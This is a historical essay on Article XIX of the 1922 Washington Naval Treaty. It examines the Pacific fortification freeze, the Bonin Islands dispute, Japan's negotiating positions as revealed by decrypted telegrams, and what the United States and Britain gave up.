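| British Empire | Builds two new ships, then scraps four older ones | 20, down from 22 | 604,450 | 582,050 |

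(The announcement as Kawakami prints it gives Britain 592,050 tons, but its own subtraction yields 582,050. The treaty's lists weigh some of the British and Japanese ships differently, so their totals do not match these exactly.)

The adjustment lowered Japan's tonnage slightly, from 59.9 to 59.6 per cent of the American total. Japan fell further behind in the newest, "post-Jutland" ships, whose designs took account of the 1916 battle of Jutland, the largest clash of battleships in the First World War. Under Hughes's original plan, Japan and the United States would each have had one such ship. After the adjustment, Japan had two and the United States three. Britain, whose only such ship was the partly post-Jutland *Hood*, gained the right to build two more, each of up to 35,000 tons.

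To save one Japanese battleship, the powers agreed to finish two American ones and build two new British ones during what was meant to be a ten-year holiday from building. They also raised the long-term ceilings 5 per cent above Hughes's first proposal, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 tons for Japan.

Japan had domestic reasons for keeping the *Mutsu*, even though a navy that cared only about relative strength should have given it up. Kawakami wrote that Japanese engineers had designed the ship, that taxpayers had made heavy sacrifices for it, and that the country lacked the steel to replace it quickly if relations with another power deteriorated. Agreeing to destroy a finished battleship would also have made the delegation an easy target for its critics at home.

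Kato made a separate concession when he accepted the matching increases. He could have argued that Hughes had wrongly listed the finished *Mutsu* as unfinished, and that correcting the mistake should raise Japan's share. By agreeing that the other navies must grow in proportion, he accepted that 60 per cent was the proper ratio, however the *Mutsu* was counted.

### Was the Bonin group part of Japan?

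The December announcement exempted "Japan proper" without specifying which islands that included. Hughes, Balfour and Kato, according to Kawakami, shared an understanding that the phrase did not cover the Bonin Islands or Amami-Oshima, so the freeze would apply to both. Their first draft of Article XIX followed this understanding. Kato seems to have agreed readily, though Kawakami did not know whether Kato had instructions to do so.

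The Japanese government disagreed, holding that the Bonins were part of Japan proper and that it could fortify them as it chose. It pointed out that the metropolitan government of Tokyo ran the islands directly. It also argued that restricting them would be unfair, because the United States had kept the right to fortify Hawaii, which was 2,100 nautical miles from San Francisco, while the Bonins were about 500 from Japan.

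The Bonins also had some military value. They lie close to the direct line between Guam and Tokyo, so guns and a harbour there could have obstructed an American fleet coming from the south. But the freeze at Guam had already made such an approach much harder. Kawakami reports that Kato himself thought the Four-Power Treaty and the end of the American base projects protected Japan well enough.

The claim to Amami-Oshima was weaker, because Kato had probably offered that island himself. The "Oshima" in the minutes of 2 December is most likely Amami-Oshima, which the Press Association's January list also calls "Osima", although Oshima is a common Japanese place name. If so, the Japanese government was trying to take back part of what its delegate had offered to obtain the freeze.

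Hughes would not allow any new military works on the Bonins. In January Kato suggested a compromise: the treaty would not mention the disputed islands, but Japan would promise separately to leave them as they were. Hughes and Balfour wanted the promise in the treaty. Kawakami called Kato's proposal flimsy, because a separate note would bind Japan just as firmly as a treaty article, and he blamed national "face" for the delay. He was right that Kato's offer conceded the military question. The remaining dispute was whether a treaty with foreign powers should define which islands were part of Japan.

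The phrase "Japan proper" was also causing trouble in the Four-Power Treaty, from which Japan now wanted to exclude its home islands. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Shidehara* (1922) records a talk on 14 January between Hughes and Baron Shidehara Kijuro, the Japanese ambassador and one of Kato's fellow delegates. Hughes said he had thought the phrase was clear until Kato told him that some people in Japan counted the Bonins in it. He wanted no uncertainty, so Shidehara suggested writing "the four main islands composing Japan proper". That wording would have left the Bonins out of "Japan proper" in the Four-Power Treaty while Tokyo's claim that they were part of it was still holding up Article XIX. The final supplement to the Four-Power Treaty avoided the phrase.

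### Balfour's rectangle

Balfour tried to avoid having to define Japan proper by drawing a zone on the map. The powers would freeze all fortifications between the equator and 30° north, and between 110° and 180° east. The northern boundary ran just south of Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's four main islands, so all four fell outside the zone.

But the rectangle treated the powers unequally. It included the Bonins, Amami-Oshima and the Loochoo Islands, and left out the Aleutians and all the British islands south of the equator. Kawakami reports a suspicion that Britain wanted to fortify some of those southern islands, where the original American plan would have frozen fortifications. The Japanese objected strongly, and Balfour's scheme failed.

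By then the dispute had become a political issue in Tokyo. *A Long List*, a set of press cables of 16 January 1922, reported that the diplomatic advisory council had backed the cabinet's decision to "insist firmly" on treating the Bonin and Loochoo islands as part of the Japanese mainland. It also described growing opposition in Japan to the delegation, which critics accused of conceding too much to the Americans and the British, especially on the exemption for the South Pacific.

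Kato now had to bargain with his own government. On 23 January the Tokyo newspaper *Kokumin* reported that he had threatened to resign unless it gave way. The next day's cables, published as *World Problems*, reported that Shidehara and the prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, had urged the advisory council to accept the British and American view because the dispute might wreck the whole naval agreement. By then the delegates had finished drafting every part of the treaty except Article XIX. The Japanese delegation had agreed to leave the Bonins unfortified and was waiting for Tokyo's consent, which reached Washington by 30 January.

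### The final wording

The table sets the final clause beside the earlier versions. "Unclear" means that the announcement of 15 December could be read either way.

| Islands | Kato's request and offer, 2 December | Announcement, 15 December | Balfour's rectangle, January | Article XIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guam and the Philippines | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| Hawaii | Frozen | Free | Free | Free |
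| Aleutians | Not mentioned | Unclear | Free | Frozen |
| Hong Kong | Not mentioned | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| British islands south of the equator, such as Fiji | Not mentioned | Frozen | Free | Frozen, except Australian territories and New Zealand |
| Formosa and the Pescadores | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| Amami-Oshima | Probably frozen | Unclear | Frozen | Frozen |
| Bonins | Not named | Unclear | Frozen | Frozen |
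| Kuriles | Not named | Unclear | Free | Frozen |

Japan lost the argument about the Bonins and Amami-Oshima, and its list of restricted islands grew from the three names in the December minutes to six. Kawakami regarded the January talks as a waste of time. But the United States also accepted a freeze in the Aleutians, and Britain accepted one on many of its islands south of the equator, which left both with less freedom than Balfour's rectangle would have given them.

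The Press Association's list of 30 January mentions neither the Aleutians nor the Kuriles, but the treaty that the conference adopted two days later names both. The reporter may have left them out of a summary. A late exchange of one for the other could also explain the difference, since the two chains look like a pair, and a base in either could have threatened the other side of the Pacific.

The wording spared Japan some embarrassment. Article XIX does not contain the words "Japan proper". The American and British paragraphs use the phrase "insular possessions", but the Japanese one uses "insular territories and possessions". A Japanese official could therefore maintain that the Bonins were home territory that Japan had agreed not to fortify, and *World Problems* described the settlement that way. Kawakami had heard that Shidehara wrote the final version and Hughes and Balfour accepted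 it readily.

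## Did the clause buy Japan's consent?

The clause probably did not buy Japan's consent, if that means winning over a government that would otherwise have refused. Japanese telegrams that American codebreakers read during the conference suggest that the government would have accepted 60 per cent without a freeze on bases if it had seen no alternative. The freeze still mattered because it gave Japan's navy something it wanted and gave Kato Tomosaburo a reason he could offer at home for accepting fewer ships.

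The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* gives the usual account, in which Kato broke the deadlock over 60 and 70 per cent by accepting the American figure and asking for the fortification freeze in return. That is roughly what happened, but people often get more for a concession than they would have settled for. Whether the freeze was decisive depends on Japan's reservation point, the worst terms it would have accepted.

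### The deciphered telegrams

Governments rarely leave a record of their reservation point, but Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau in New York, funded jointly by the US State and War Departments, came close to finding Japan's. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, an article from the US National Security Agency, credits Yardley and a staff of fourteen with several thousand translations during the conference. Yardley later put many of the Japanese messages into a book manuscript, which federal marshals seized from his publisher in 1933. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle 1985) uses the manuscript to trace the messages by date. It mostly summarises the American translations, so the exact Japanese wording is uncertain.

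On 20 October 1921, three weeks before the conference opened, the Japanese government told its delegates that it might reduce its forces if Japan kept its "proper ratio" to the American and British fleets and the state of the Pacific remained substantially unchanged. An American military intelligence summary that month predicted that Japan would care more about fortifications than about ratios. So when Kato asked for a freeze in December, he was not inventing an excuse for giving way on ships.

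The government had not yet decided what the proper ratio was. On 16 November the delegation proposed 10:7 to Tokyo and warned that it might have to change the figure. Three days later the government replied with ratios ranging from 10:7.5 to 10:7. Markle concludes that the demand for 70 per cent came from the delegation in Washington. The figure was much older, though, and the navy's committee had pressed it on Kato in July. Still, the telegrams suggest that the navy required 70 per cent but the cabinet had never made it a condition of signing.

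In the most revealing message, dated 28 November, the government told the delegates to avoid a "clash" with the United States and Britain and gave them four positions to take in turn. The table adds the tonnage each position would have allowed Japan if the United States had 500,000 tons, the long-term ceiling Hughes first proposed.

| Position | Ratio | Japan's tons | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
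| 1 | 10:7 | 350,000 | None listed |
| 2 | 10:6.5 | 325,000 | None listed |
| 3 | 10:6 | 300,000 | Japan keeps the *Mutsu* and scraps the *Settsu*; the powers reduce or freeze Pacific fortifications |
| 4 | 10:6 | 300,000 | Hughes's plan as it stood, which the delegates should avoid if possible |

Kato eventually got position 3 almost exactly. But position 4 is the best evidence of Japan's reservation point, and it contained neither the freeze nor the *Mutsu*. The government told Kato to avoid position 4 if he could, but did not tell him to refuse it. He might have needed further permission before accepting it. Still, a government prepared to walk away rather than accept those terms is unlikely to have listed them among its own plans, in the same message that told its delegates not to quarrel.

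*The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* reports only that the delegates could accept 5:5:3 if pressed. This omits the difference between positions 3 and 4, which makes the freeze look irrelevant. But the government preferred to accept 60 per cent with the freeze as part of the terms.

The order of the list fits poorly with the view that Japan valued bases above ships. Taken literally, it means the government preferred 10:6.5 to a package of 10:6, the freeze and the *Mutsu*, although the difference in ratio was only 25,000 tons, less than one new battleship of the largest permitted size. But the government may have assumed that a freeze would accompany the higher ratios too, since it had asked for both in October. Kato seems to have acted on his view that the bases mattered more. He raised the bases with Balfour three days after the government sent its list, and he does not offer 10:6.5 in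 any of the messages that Markle describes.

### What Japan could afford

Japan's reservation point was low because it expected to do badly if the conference failed. On 1 December Kato warned his government that failure would probably start a naval race, in which Japan's fleet would fall below the 60 per cent ratio it was resisting. He considered this outcome worse than anything under discussion in Washington. Japan would also have lost its chance of a freeze, and it could no longer count on the alliance with Britain.

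Japan was already struggling to pay for the naval race. Markle writes that naval construction took as much as a third of the national budget, and Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer describes a postwar recession that lasted from 1919 to 1921. Asada writes that Kato knew continuing the race "spelled financial ruin". In March 1921, Kato had said that Japan might give up part of its building programme. After Hughes's opening speech, Japan's ambassador in London, Hayashi, telegraphed his general approval and urged the government to spend the savings on improvements at home.

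The cabinet also had political reasons to want an agreement. In late November, the Hokitika Guardian printed a United Press message from Tokyo warning that the cabinet might fall if armaments were not reduced. Accepting 60 per cent would anger the navy and the nationalists, but without a treaty the ministers might have lost their jobs.

Some of Japan's fear may have been exaggerated. According to the U.S. State Department's text of the telegram, Hughes told his ambassador in Tokyo that the alternative to stopping was "competition in production", but he had reason to doubt that Congress would pay for a much larger navy. Kato had no access to American telegrams, but he could see how many ships the United States was already building.

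This helps explain Kato's immediate decision to accept Hughes's plan, which Asada calls "intuitive" and attributes chiefly to a wish to improve relations with the United States. Yet Asada also writes that Kato accepted 60 per cent in return for the freeze. Both can be true if Kato decided on 12 November to accept and then spent a month finding out what he could get in return. He still needed his government and navy to agree, so his private decision does not show what they would have accepted.

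### Was the acceptance unconditional?

A dispatch from Tokyo on 15 December, which appears in Papers Past's *Disarmament*, stated that the Japanese government had officially announced its acceptance of the 5:5:3 plan "unconditionally". This looks like strong evidence against the claim that Japan consented in exchange for the freeze, particularly as reporters in Washington had used the same word the day before.

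The private telegrams suggest that the clause did not buy Japan's consent. On 10 December Japan's government gave up the 10:7 ratio because the Americans and British would not move and it wanted the conference to succeed. According to Markle, it decided in the same exchange that it would need an agreement to keep the Pacific as it was to counter any unease over the concession. It was willing to leave Hawaii out if the United States strongly objected.

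The word "necessary" is the best support in the record for the view that the freeze was decisive. But the government needed the freeze to calm people who disliked the ratio, and it gave other reasons for accepting the ratio itself. The public announcement may have meant only that Japan had stopped disputing the number. A government that wanted credit abroad for its generosity also had little reason to publicize what it had received in return.

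### Better defence, or a better excuse?

The freeze could have helped Kato by making Japan safer, by giving him an argument to use at home, or by persuading the people whose approval he needed. The evidence is strongest for the first of these. Kato telegraphed on 10 December that the vital point was to include Guam and the Philippines, and five days later he called the result "very advantageous to the national defence of Japan". He was defending his own bargain, so better evidence comes from General Tanaka, the delegation's chief army adviser, who reported in January that the naval advisers were eager to restrict fortifications at Guam and in the Philippines. The naval advisers were led by Kato Kanji, the ratio's fiercest opponent, and had no reason to overstate the settlement's benefits.

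The freeze was less useful as an argument for persuading the Japanese public to accept a 10:6 ratio. Balfour had suggested using it this way on 1 December, in the private talk that is missing from the American minutes. Markle found an account of it among the deciphered messages. Kato told Balfour that the Japanese people saw the reports of American spending on Guam and the Philippines "as an American menace", so he found it hard to treat bases and ships separately. Balfour asked whether an understanding on Pacific defences might help to explain the ratio to the public, and Kato said it would.

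Kato's own government had partly created the public opinion he had to satisfy. In early December it told the delegation that it had worked with the navy ministry and "guided certain suitable Japanese newspapers" towards supporting 70 per cent. It warned that it could not control opinion for much longer, and that nationalists and military associations would protest if Japan gave way. Yet according to a report from Tokyo of about 1 December, reproduced on Papers Past, the general public refused to get excited about the ratio. The government had been campaigning for a figure that it had already allowed its delegates to abandon, which can only have made their task harder.

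Many Japanese editors were not persuaded. According to the New Zealand Herald's *European Navies* (1921), the *Kokumin* took America's insistence on such a small ratio as a sign that it planned to "threaten and overpower Japan". The *Yorozu Choho* declared that Japan no longer had a right to interfere in world affairs, "not even in the Far East". The Hokitika Guardian reported that the *Asahi* attacked the delegates for not insisting on 70 per cent, and that protesters handed out pamphlets entitled "Punish America". In January the *Yorozu Choho* criticised the freeze itself, calling the inclusion of the Bonin Islands a "blunder".

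However, Kato did not need the newspapers' support as long as the government and senior naval officers backed him. The cabinet seems to have been easy to persuade. On 17 November Prime Minister Takahashi told the American ambassador that his government was satisfied with the proposed proportion, subject to "slight modifications". Within a week, before Kato had asked for the freeze, the ambassador expected the cabinet to abandon him if he took an extreme position.

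*The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, a report from early December, describes how the foreign minister, Uchida, presented the matter to the Privy Council, the emperor's senior advisers. Warren explained that Uchida was yielding on the ratio as part of a general agreement that included fortifications. But Uchida's main argument to the council was that the United States, Britain and France would stand together and that Japan must not be left alone. He did not mention 60 or 70 per cent. The councillors understood that Japan would not insist on 70 and did not discuss it. Some asked about the British alliance instead. The council was satisfied with the talks so far and asked only for another report once the agreements were more definite.

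Admiral Togo's consent is harder to explain. Asada does not report that Togo made his approval of 60 per cent depend on the islands, and he may have needed little persuading once Kato had told him the alternatives. But if the freeze won anyone over, it was more likely a senior officer such as Togo than a member of the cabinet, because an officer who expected to fight the American fleet near Japan could easily see why it mattered that Guam had no dockyard.

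### The other inducements

Japan also got to keep the *Mutsu*, a concession that the public could understand more easily than a ban on dry docks in Guam. The government put the ship and the freeze together in position 3, so its list does not show which it valued more. But in a cable from about 1 December, available on Papers Past, semi-official Japanese sources said there was "no risk of final disagreement" even if the Americans insisted on scrapping the *Mutsu*, so the ship was probably not decisive either. Keeping it was also worth less at home because the United States got to keep battleships in exchange that it would otherwise have scrapped, and several Japanese newspapers protested violently about this.

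The Four-Power Treaty probably mattered more to the civilians. It addressed the fear of isolation that Uchida had raised with the Privy Council. According to the same United Press message that predicted trouble for the cabinet, well-informed Japanese thought an assurance of peace in the Pacific would make the ratio of ships "relatively a trivial matter". Japan was about to lose its one major ally, so its government may have valued a place in the new group above 50,000 tons of battleship, even though the treaty promised no military help.

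Japan may also have agreed because the conference left its existing privileges in China alone. According to Hattori (2021), in *The Washington Conference and East Asia, 1921-1922*, the cabinet instructed its delegates on 13 October not to discuss Japan's leased territories in China or the South Manchurian Railway. On 21 November the American delegate Elihu Root introduced a resolution to respect China's territory and independence. Kato asked whether it could affect the powers' existing interests, and Root assured him that it would not touch privileges China had already granted. A week later the Japanese government listed 10:6 among the terms it might accept. The timing does not prove a trade, but if Root had threatened Japan's position in Manchuria, the cabinet would have had a much stronger reason to leave than the difference between 10:7 and 10:6.

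### If Hughes had refused

If Hughes had rejected the freeze on 2 December and offered only his original plan, Kato would probably have fought for the *Mutsu* and the Four-Power Treaty, and perhaps returned to Hughes's idea of letting either side end the treaty if the other fortified its islands. He would then have had to ask his government whether it would accept position 4. Given what he had just written about a naval race, it is hard to imagine him recommending that Japan leave the conference.

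The January dispute over the Bonins gives some idea of how Kato would have reasoned. He told his government that Japan had accepted the 10:6 ratio on condition of the freeze, so its acceptance would in theory lapse if the powers failed to agree on the freeze. Japan could then agree to the new list of islands, insist on the December announcement, or withdraw its acceptance of the ratio. He thought only the first choice was practical and concluded that there was "nothing to do but accept it".

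This is the clearest statement by any Japanese negotiator that the two terms depended on each other, but the man who made it did not think Japan could act on it. The episode is an imperfect test of whether the clause bought Japan's consent, because Hughes and Balfour were still offering to leave Guam and the Philippines unfortified, and Kato had to decide whether to lose that offer over two small island groups. If the Americans had withdrawn the whole freeze in January, after Japan had publicly accepted the ratio, Kato would have faced a much angrier navy and might have lost his authority.

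A refusal in December would therefore probably have led to a treaty with the same ratio but less support in Japan, where many naval officers resented the ratio even with the freeze.

### Did the decrypts change the American terms?

Yardley compared the negotiation to a poker game in which one player has seen the other's hidden card. The National Security Agency's historians have largely agreed with him. The agency's *Yardley and Yap* states that the United States "out-negotiated" Japan thanks to the bureau, and *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* adds that after reading the message of 28 November, Hughes only had to keep pressing. Markle names two earlier writers on codebreaking, Ladislas Farago and Ronald Lewin, who also gave the decrypts much of the credit.

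Markle himself disagrees, concluding that the telegrams confirmed Hughes's position and did not change it. The dates support him. Hughes announced the ratio on 12 November, called it "essential" a week later, and told his ambassador on 27 November that he would stand by his proposal. The Japanese government sent its four positions the next day, and Yardley's bureau did not decode them until 2 December. The decoded positions cannot have been the source of terms that Hughes had been defending for three weeks, but knowing them may have stopped him from softening those terms later. That is hard to rule out, because nobody can know what compromise he might have offered if he had known less.

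On fortifications, Hughes moved towards Japan. On 2 December, the day the bureau decoded the message, he told Kato that he would consider a freeze. Decrypts took between a day and two weeks to reach him, so he may not have seen it before the meeting. He had almost certainly read it by the middle of the month, when he agreed to the freeze, and by then he knew that the Japanese government had a fourth position with no freeze in it. A negotiator who wanted to concede as little as possible would have waited for Kato to reach that position.

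According to Markle, Hughes had learned before the conference how much Japan wanted the freeze and had kept it in reserve to trade. He gave up little by agreeing to it, because he did not expect Congress to fund the bases anyway.

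## What did the United States and Britain give up?

Until at least the end of 1936, the United States gave up the right to build a fleet base at Guam or in the Philippines, and Britain gave up the right to fortify Hong Kong further. Hughes thought the American concession was small because he didn't expect Congress to fund such bases in peacetime. American naval critics thought it was among the most damaging parts of the treaty, but they were considering what would happen in a war, so they disagreed with Hughes less than it seems.

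### Would Congress have paid for the bases?

The record before 1922 mostly supports Hughes. The United States took Guam and the Philippines from Spain in 1898, and its navy soon wanted a proper base in the region. In December 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt told Congress that a base in the Philippines "ought not to be longer postponed" and that the lack of one would be ruinous in a war. Congress had voted $233,000 in 1902 and $300,000 in 1903 for Cavite, the small naval station in Manila Bay. Even allowing for the rise in prices, these sums together were a small fraction of the average amount the country had spent on each of the fifteen unfinished capital ships that Hughes offered to scrap in 1921. Without that allowance, they were about a fortieth.

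Braisted (1994), in *The Evolution of the United States Navy's Strategic Assessments in the Pacific*, mentions a bitter dispute between the army and the navy over Philippine base plans, which must have weakened their case and made it easier for Congress to wait.

Congress was more willing to pay for guns than for dockyards, and it had already funded harbour defences at Manila. Braisted lists eight 14-inch guns, eight 12-inch rifles, 24 mortars and eleven batteries of six-inch guns on Corregidor and the neighbouring islands at the mouth of Manila Bay. Hughes's argument is therefore weaker for forts than for dockyards, although Article XIX froze both.

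Congress's spending after 1922 also supports him. Article XIX left the United States free to build in Hawaii, but in September 1923 Captain F. H. Schofield of the US Navy complained that Pearl Harbor still had no large protected anchorage for the fleet. In *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy*, a confidential lecture at the Army War College, Schofield (1923) told his audience to expect "no real naval base nearer the Philippines than San Francisco". Congress had not yet provided the $30 million needed to modernise the remaining battleships, or money for any of the new cruisers the navy wanted. In late 1924 Admiral Edward Eberle, the chief of naval operations, conceded that Congress's reluctance to spend would for some years keep the navy less ready than its war plans required.

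This later evidence is harder to interpret, though, because the treaty itself may have made Congress less willing to spend. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, argues that Congress hesitated to pay for warships in the 1920s and 1930s because another naval agreement might limit or scrap them.

The years before 1922 don't show what Congress would have done if the conference had failed. Before the First World War, American strategists considered Germany more dangerous than Japan and kept their most powerful ships in the Atlantic. By 1921 the German threat was gone and the Pacific had become a higher priority. A month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". John Maurer, who quotes the remark in The National Interest, still believes that Hughes judged Congress correctly, but only for peacetime.

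### The case against the freeze

William Howard Gardiner made the most sweeping attack on the concession. Teaching American History's index page *William Howard Gardiner* lists him as the author of the April 1922 essay "A Naval View of the Washington Treaties". The title is a little misleading, because Gardiner was a civilian. When he was quarrelling publicly with President Hoover, he was president of the Navy League, which campaigned for a bigger fleet. Time's *White House to War*, written during that quarrel, reported that he had been a chemist and worked in electrical engineering and had never served in the navy, but that he knew naval problems well enough for the General Board to welcome him as a colleague.

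Gardiner played down the scrapping of finished battleships, the part of the treaty that the public admired. He pointed out that most of the ships on the scrap list were too old, slow or weakly armed to fight in a modern fleet. Some American naval authorities had wanted for years to get rid of 15 of the 17 American ones just to save the trouble of running them, so the United States gave up very little by sinking these ships.

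In the text reproduced by Teaching American History, Gardiner concluded that the freeze on Pacific bases amounted to "virtually complete disarmament by the United States in the Far East". He thought Britain had lost nearly as much there. He compared a fleet beyond reach of its base to a gun firing at a target at twice its range, where having a bigger gun than the enemy does not help. He believed Japan had planned this from the start, and that its argument over a fleet ratio of 60 or 70 per cent was "a cloud of dust" to hide its real objective.

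He was partly right about the plan. Before the conference, Japan's government told its delegates that it wanted the Pacific left substantially unchanged. But its navy was serious about the 70 per cent ratio, as Kato Kanji's tears showed.

"Disarmament" is also the wrong word for what happened at Guam, because a country disarms when it gives up weapons it has. Gardiner himself wrote of "so-called naval bases" and the mere beginnings of them. Japan could have taken Guam quickly in 1921, before the treaty. The United States gave up the chance to change that by fortifying the island, which was a real loss but a smaller one than giving up existing defenses. Gardiner was more open-minded about the consequences than his language suggests. He called the region a "localized experiment in disarmament" and allowed that Japan, once free of any threat, might choose a milder policy.

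Schofield, a serving officer, made a narrower case. He told the Army War College that sea power consisted of ships, men and bases, and that the treaty had taken away every possible outlying base in the Pacific except one. He said the United States had given up its new battleships and its right to build bases in exchange for better international feeling, "but no one gave us anything".

That last complaint is unfair, because Japan had dropped its claim to 70 per cent, accepted a freeze on fortifications in Formosa and lost its alliance with Britain. Schofield discounted the end of the alliance because he thought Britain and Japan still had a very cordial understanding. Braisted shows that American planners kept preparing for a war against both countries through the 1920s, so they evidently did not feel that the treaty had reduced the threat much.

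Schofield's best argument was that the American fleet would need a large harbour when it arrived. He estimated that the treaty fleet and its supply ships would number at least 600 vessels and, at sea in hostile waters, would cover a circle 40 miles across. A small harbour with a few guns would be no use to a force that size. If the Americans had to capture a large one, Japan could make them use their ships, "which are few", to fight its army, "which is great". The United States might then lose its advantage in battleships before meeting the Japanese fleet. This risk did not depend on whether the American lead was five to three or ten to seven, because it came from having no large harbour to use.

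### Hong Kong and Singapore

Britain already had a dockyard and forts at Hong Kong, about a day's steaming from Formosa. Article XIX barred Britain from expanding or strengthening either. As ships and guns improved, the colony would become harder to defend, and Britain would have no modern base from which to send a battle fleet north towards Japan.

Britain had already decided to spend its money on Singapore instead of Hong Kong. According to Schofield, the Admiralty's staff settled on developing Singapore in June 1921, five months before the conference opened. Giving up new fortifications at Hong Kong was therefore a smaller loss than its location suggests. Balfour was promising not to build defenses that his government had no firm plan to build, as Hughes was with Guam.

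Schofield noticed, with more admiration than resentment, that nobody at Washington had proposed extending the freeze to Singapore, though he thought it "fell well within the principle" of Article XIX. A British fleet at Singapore could stop any Asian navy from passing towards Australia or the Indian Ocean, so Britain had kept the base that protected most of its eastern empire. It gave up the right to fortify Hong Kong further. This was a reasonable result for Japan, since a British fleet would have much further to sail from Singapore than from Hong Kong.

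Singapore's exemption had some value to the Americans too. In September 1922 American war planners calculated that with access to Singapore, their fleet could sail directly to the western Pacific and rely on local British support. Theodore Roosevelt Jr, the assistant secretary of the navy, thought it "dangerous in the extreme" to count on a foreign base. He was probably right, because the same planning staff was also preparing for war with Britain.

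Britain kept the right to build a base at Singapore but built it almost as slowly as if it had promised not to. The International Churchill Society (2012) describes how successive British governments cut the Royal Navy's spending requests in the 1920s and early 1930s, and the large dry dock at Singapore opened only in 1938.

Britain's larger sacrifice in 1922 was its claim to a bigger navy than the United States. Gamble (1993), in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, concludes that the Cabinet disregarded the Admiralty's advice because it wanted to cut naval spending and no longer believed that battleships would decide wars at sea. Since ministers were willing to give up three centuries of naval tradition to save money, they were unlikely to press hard for a dry dock in Hong Kong.

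### Planning a war without a base

In May 1922 the American Joint Board adopted a narrow reading of Article XIX, under which the article limited forts and shore facilities but not troops, ships or other mobile forces. The board thought it unwise to send more mobile forces to the Philippines at the time, but its reading left that option open. Schofield urged a gradual build-up of submarines and aircraft there.

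According to Braisted, a September 1922 study by American war planners concluded that only a blockade could force Japan to accept American terms, and that the fleet would need an advanced base within 500 miles of Tsushima, the islands between Japan and Korea. Supplying the fleet on its way across the Pacific would take 35 per cent of the American merchant marine and every American tanker. On arrival, the navy would have to build a base from what it had brought.

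The planners disagreed about how quickly to advance. The September study judged it safest to advance in stages, taking islands in the central Pacific on the way, as the Orange plan of 1920 had proposed. In April 1923 the General Board called for an immediate advance to Manila Bay, before the garrison there fell. Schofield agreed, and warned that if the army and navy neglected their preparations they would be forced into the slow "step-by-step" advance. He wanted Manila's garrison able to hold out for two months and an army expedition ready to embark at 48 hours' notice.

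The navy's Orange plan of February 1924 left the choice to the fleet's commander and included supply schemes for both routes. The quick dash then came to look less realistic. Exercises in 1925 and 1926 showed that long-range guns could destroy the naval facilities at Manila Bay, and Article XIX prevented the army from building new forts in response. By 1928 army officers in the islands thought the forts at the bay's entrance could hold for 90 days at most. The joint plan of January 1929 no longer assumed that Manila Bay would be available, and called for a base there "or elsewhere".

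The fleet needed somewhere to repair ships on either route. A secret appendix to the navy's readiness plan therefore set out a mobile base, made up of floating dry docks and other equipment that the fleet could bring with it. There would be enough for one main base in the Philippines or nearby and a smaller one closer to Japan. A floating dry dock is a hollow steel structure that takes on water to sink low enough for a ship to enter, then pumps the water out to lift the ship clear of the sea. A large one could do much of what a dockyard at Guam would have done.

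The planners also allowed 18 months to build a dock that could lift the largest warships, and the navy did not start one. In late 1924 Admiral Coontz, by then commander of the United States Fleet, called a mobile base with docks his greatest need. But the General Board would not put a dock ahead of new ships, because it considered ships vital as well. So the American navy, given a choice, also ranked repair facilities below warships. This weakens the argument of the critics, who blamed the treaty and Congress for that ranking.

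Distance also changed the ships. Six of the 18 American battleships still burned coal in 1923, and Schofield wanted them converted to oil so that they could steam further and refuel at sea. He also wanted submarines that could scout for long periods in the western Pacific. Japan was already building larger submarines and cruisers with a longer range, which he thought was the natural result of a treaty that had denied outlying bases to both sides. In 1925 Coontz took 56 vessels, twelve of them battleships, from Hawaii to Australia and New Zealand, roughly as far as the voyage to Manila. He regarded the cruise as proof that the fleet could keep going far from home, although it was made in peacetime.

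### Did the freeze improve the American navy?

The historian John Kuehn thinks the clause did the United States some good. In an interview about his book, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Agents of Innovation* (2009), he argues that the treaty, and Article XIX in particular, spurred the navy to design a fleet that could operate almost independently of land bases. Such a fleet could advance from island to island, retake the Philippines and cut off Japan's trade. He gives the General Board much of the credit and uses the floating dry docks as one of his main examples. Pearlman (2010), reviewing the book, was entirely persuaded that the treaty had left the navy stronger by 1941.

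Later history makes the argument attractive. The Naval Historical Center's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II* describes floating docks as a significant and sometimes dramatic factor in the navy's success in that war. Without them, many damaged ships would have been lost or would have spent months returning home for repairs.

But the idea was older than the treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Movable Base* (1904) already called the floating dry dock the essential element of a temporary base. In March 1920, Commander D. C. Webb, a student at the Naval War College, proposed a dock with its own engines to support "overseas naval campaigns". The college's president endorsed the proposal, and by September, more than a year before Kato asked for the freeze, the navy had a preliminary design, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Preliminary Design Plan for a "Self-Propelled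 Floating Dry Dock"*. The plan to seize the Marshall and Caroline Islands also dates from 1920.

Other pressures also pushed the US Navy toward floating docks. In *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, Hone and Mandeles (1987) start from the fact that the British, Japanese and American navies all had to absorb new technology and cope with smaller budgets and arms treaties after 1919. The US Navy could not get money for Guam in 1920, so it already had a reason to consider floating docks. Article XIX kept that reason in place for fifteen years and ended any hope that the problem would solve itself. I would not claim a stronger effect than that, and Kuehn is careful too.

 

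Kuehn claims only that the navy drew up the blueprint in these years, not that it built most of the ships and equipment. The blueprint was useful in 1941, but for most of the treaty's life the United States had neither the base it had given up nor the docks that were supposed to replace it for repairing battleships.

### What is a right worth if its owner would not use it?

If Hughes was right about Congress, the United States compensated Japan by giving up fortifications it would not have built. Costlow thinks this is normal, and that arms control usually formalizes decisions governments have already made. This would not necessarily mean that Japan received nothing.

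The American promise not to fortify Guam had value for Japan even though Congress had not fortified the island. Congress had never decided against doing so and might still have funded a base there. Because of the treaty, Japan's planners did not have to prepare for one.

The two sides could also disagree about how likely Congress was to pay for a base at Guam. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finished base would have been worth ten units to the United States and done ten units of harm to Japan. If Hughes put the chance of funding at one in ten, he gave up one unit by promising not to build. If Kato put it at one in two, the same promise was worth five units to him. Such a trade works best when the giver does not explain how little it is giving up. A gap between the two estimates is plausible, since Hughes knew Congress well and Kato was reading newspaper reports about a second Rosyth.

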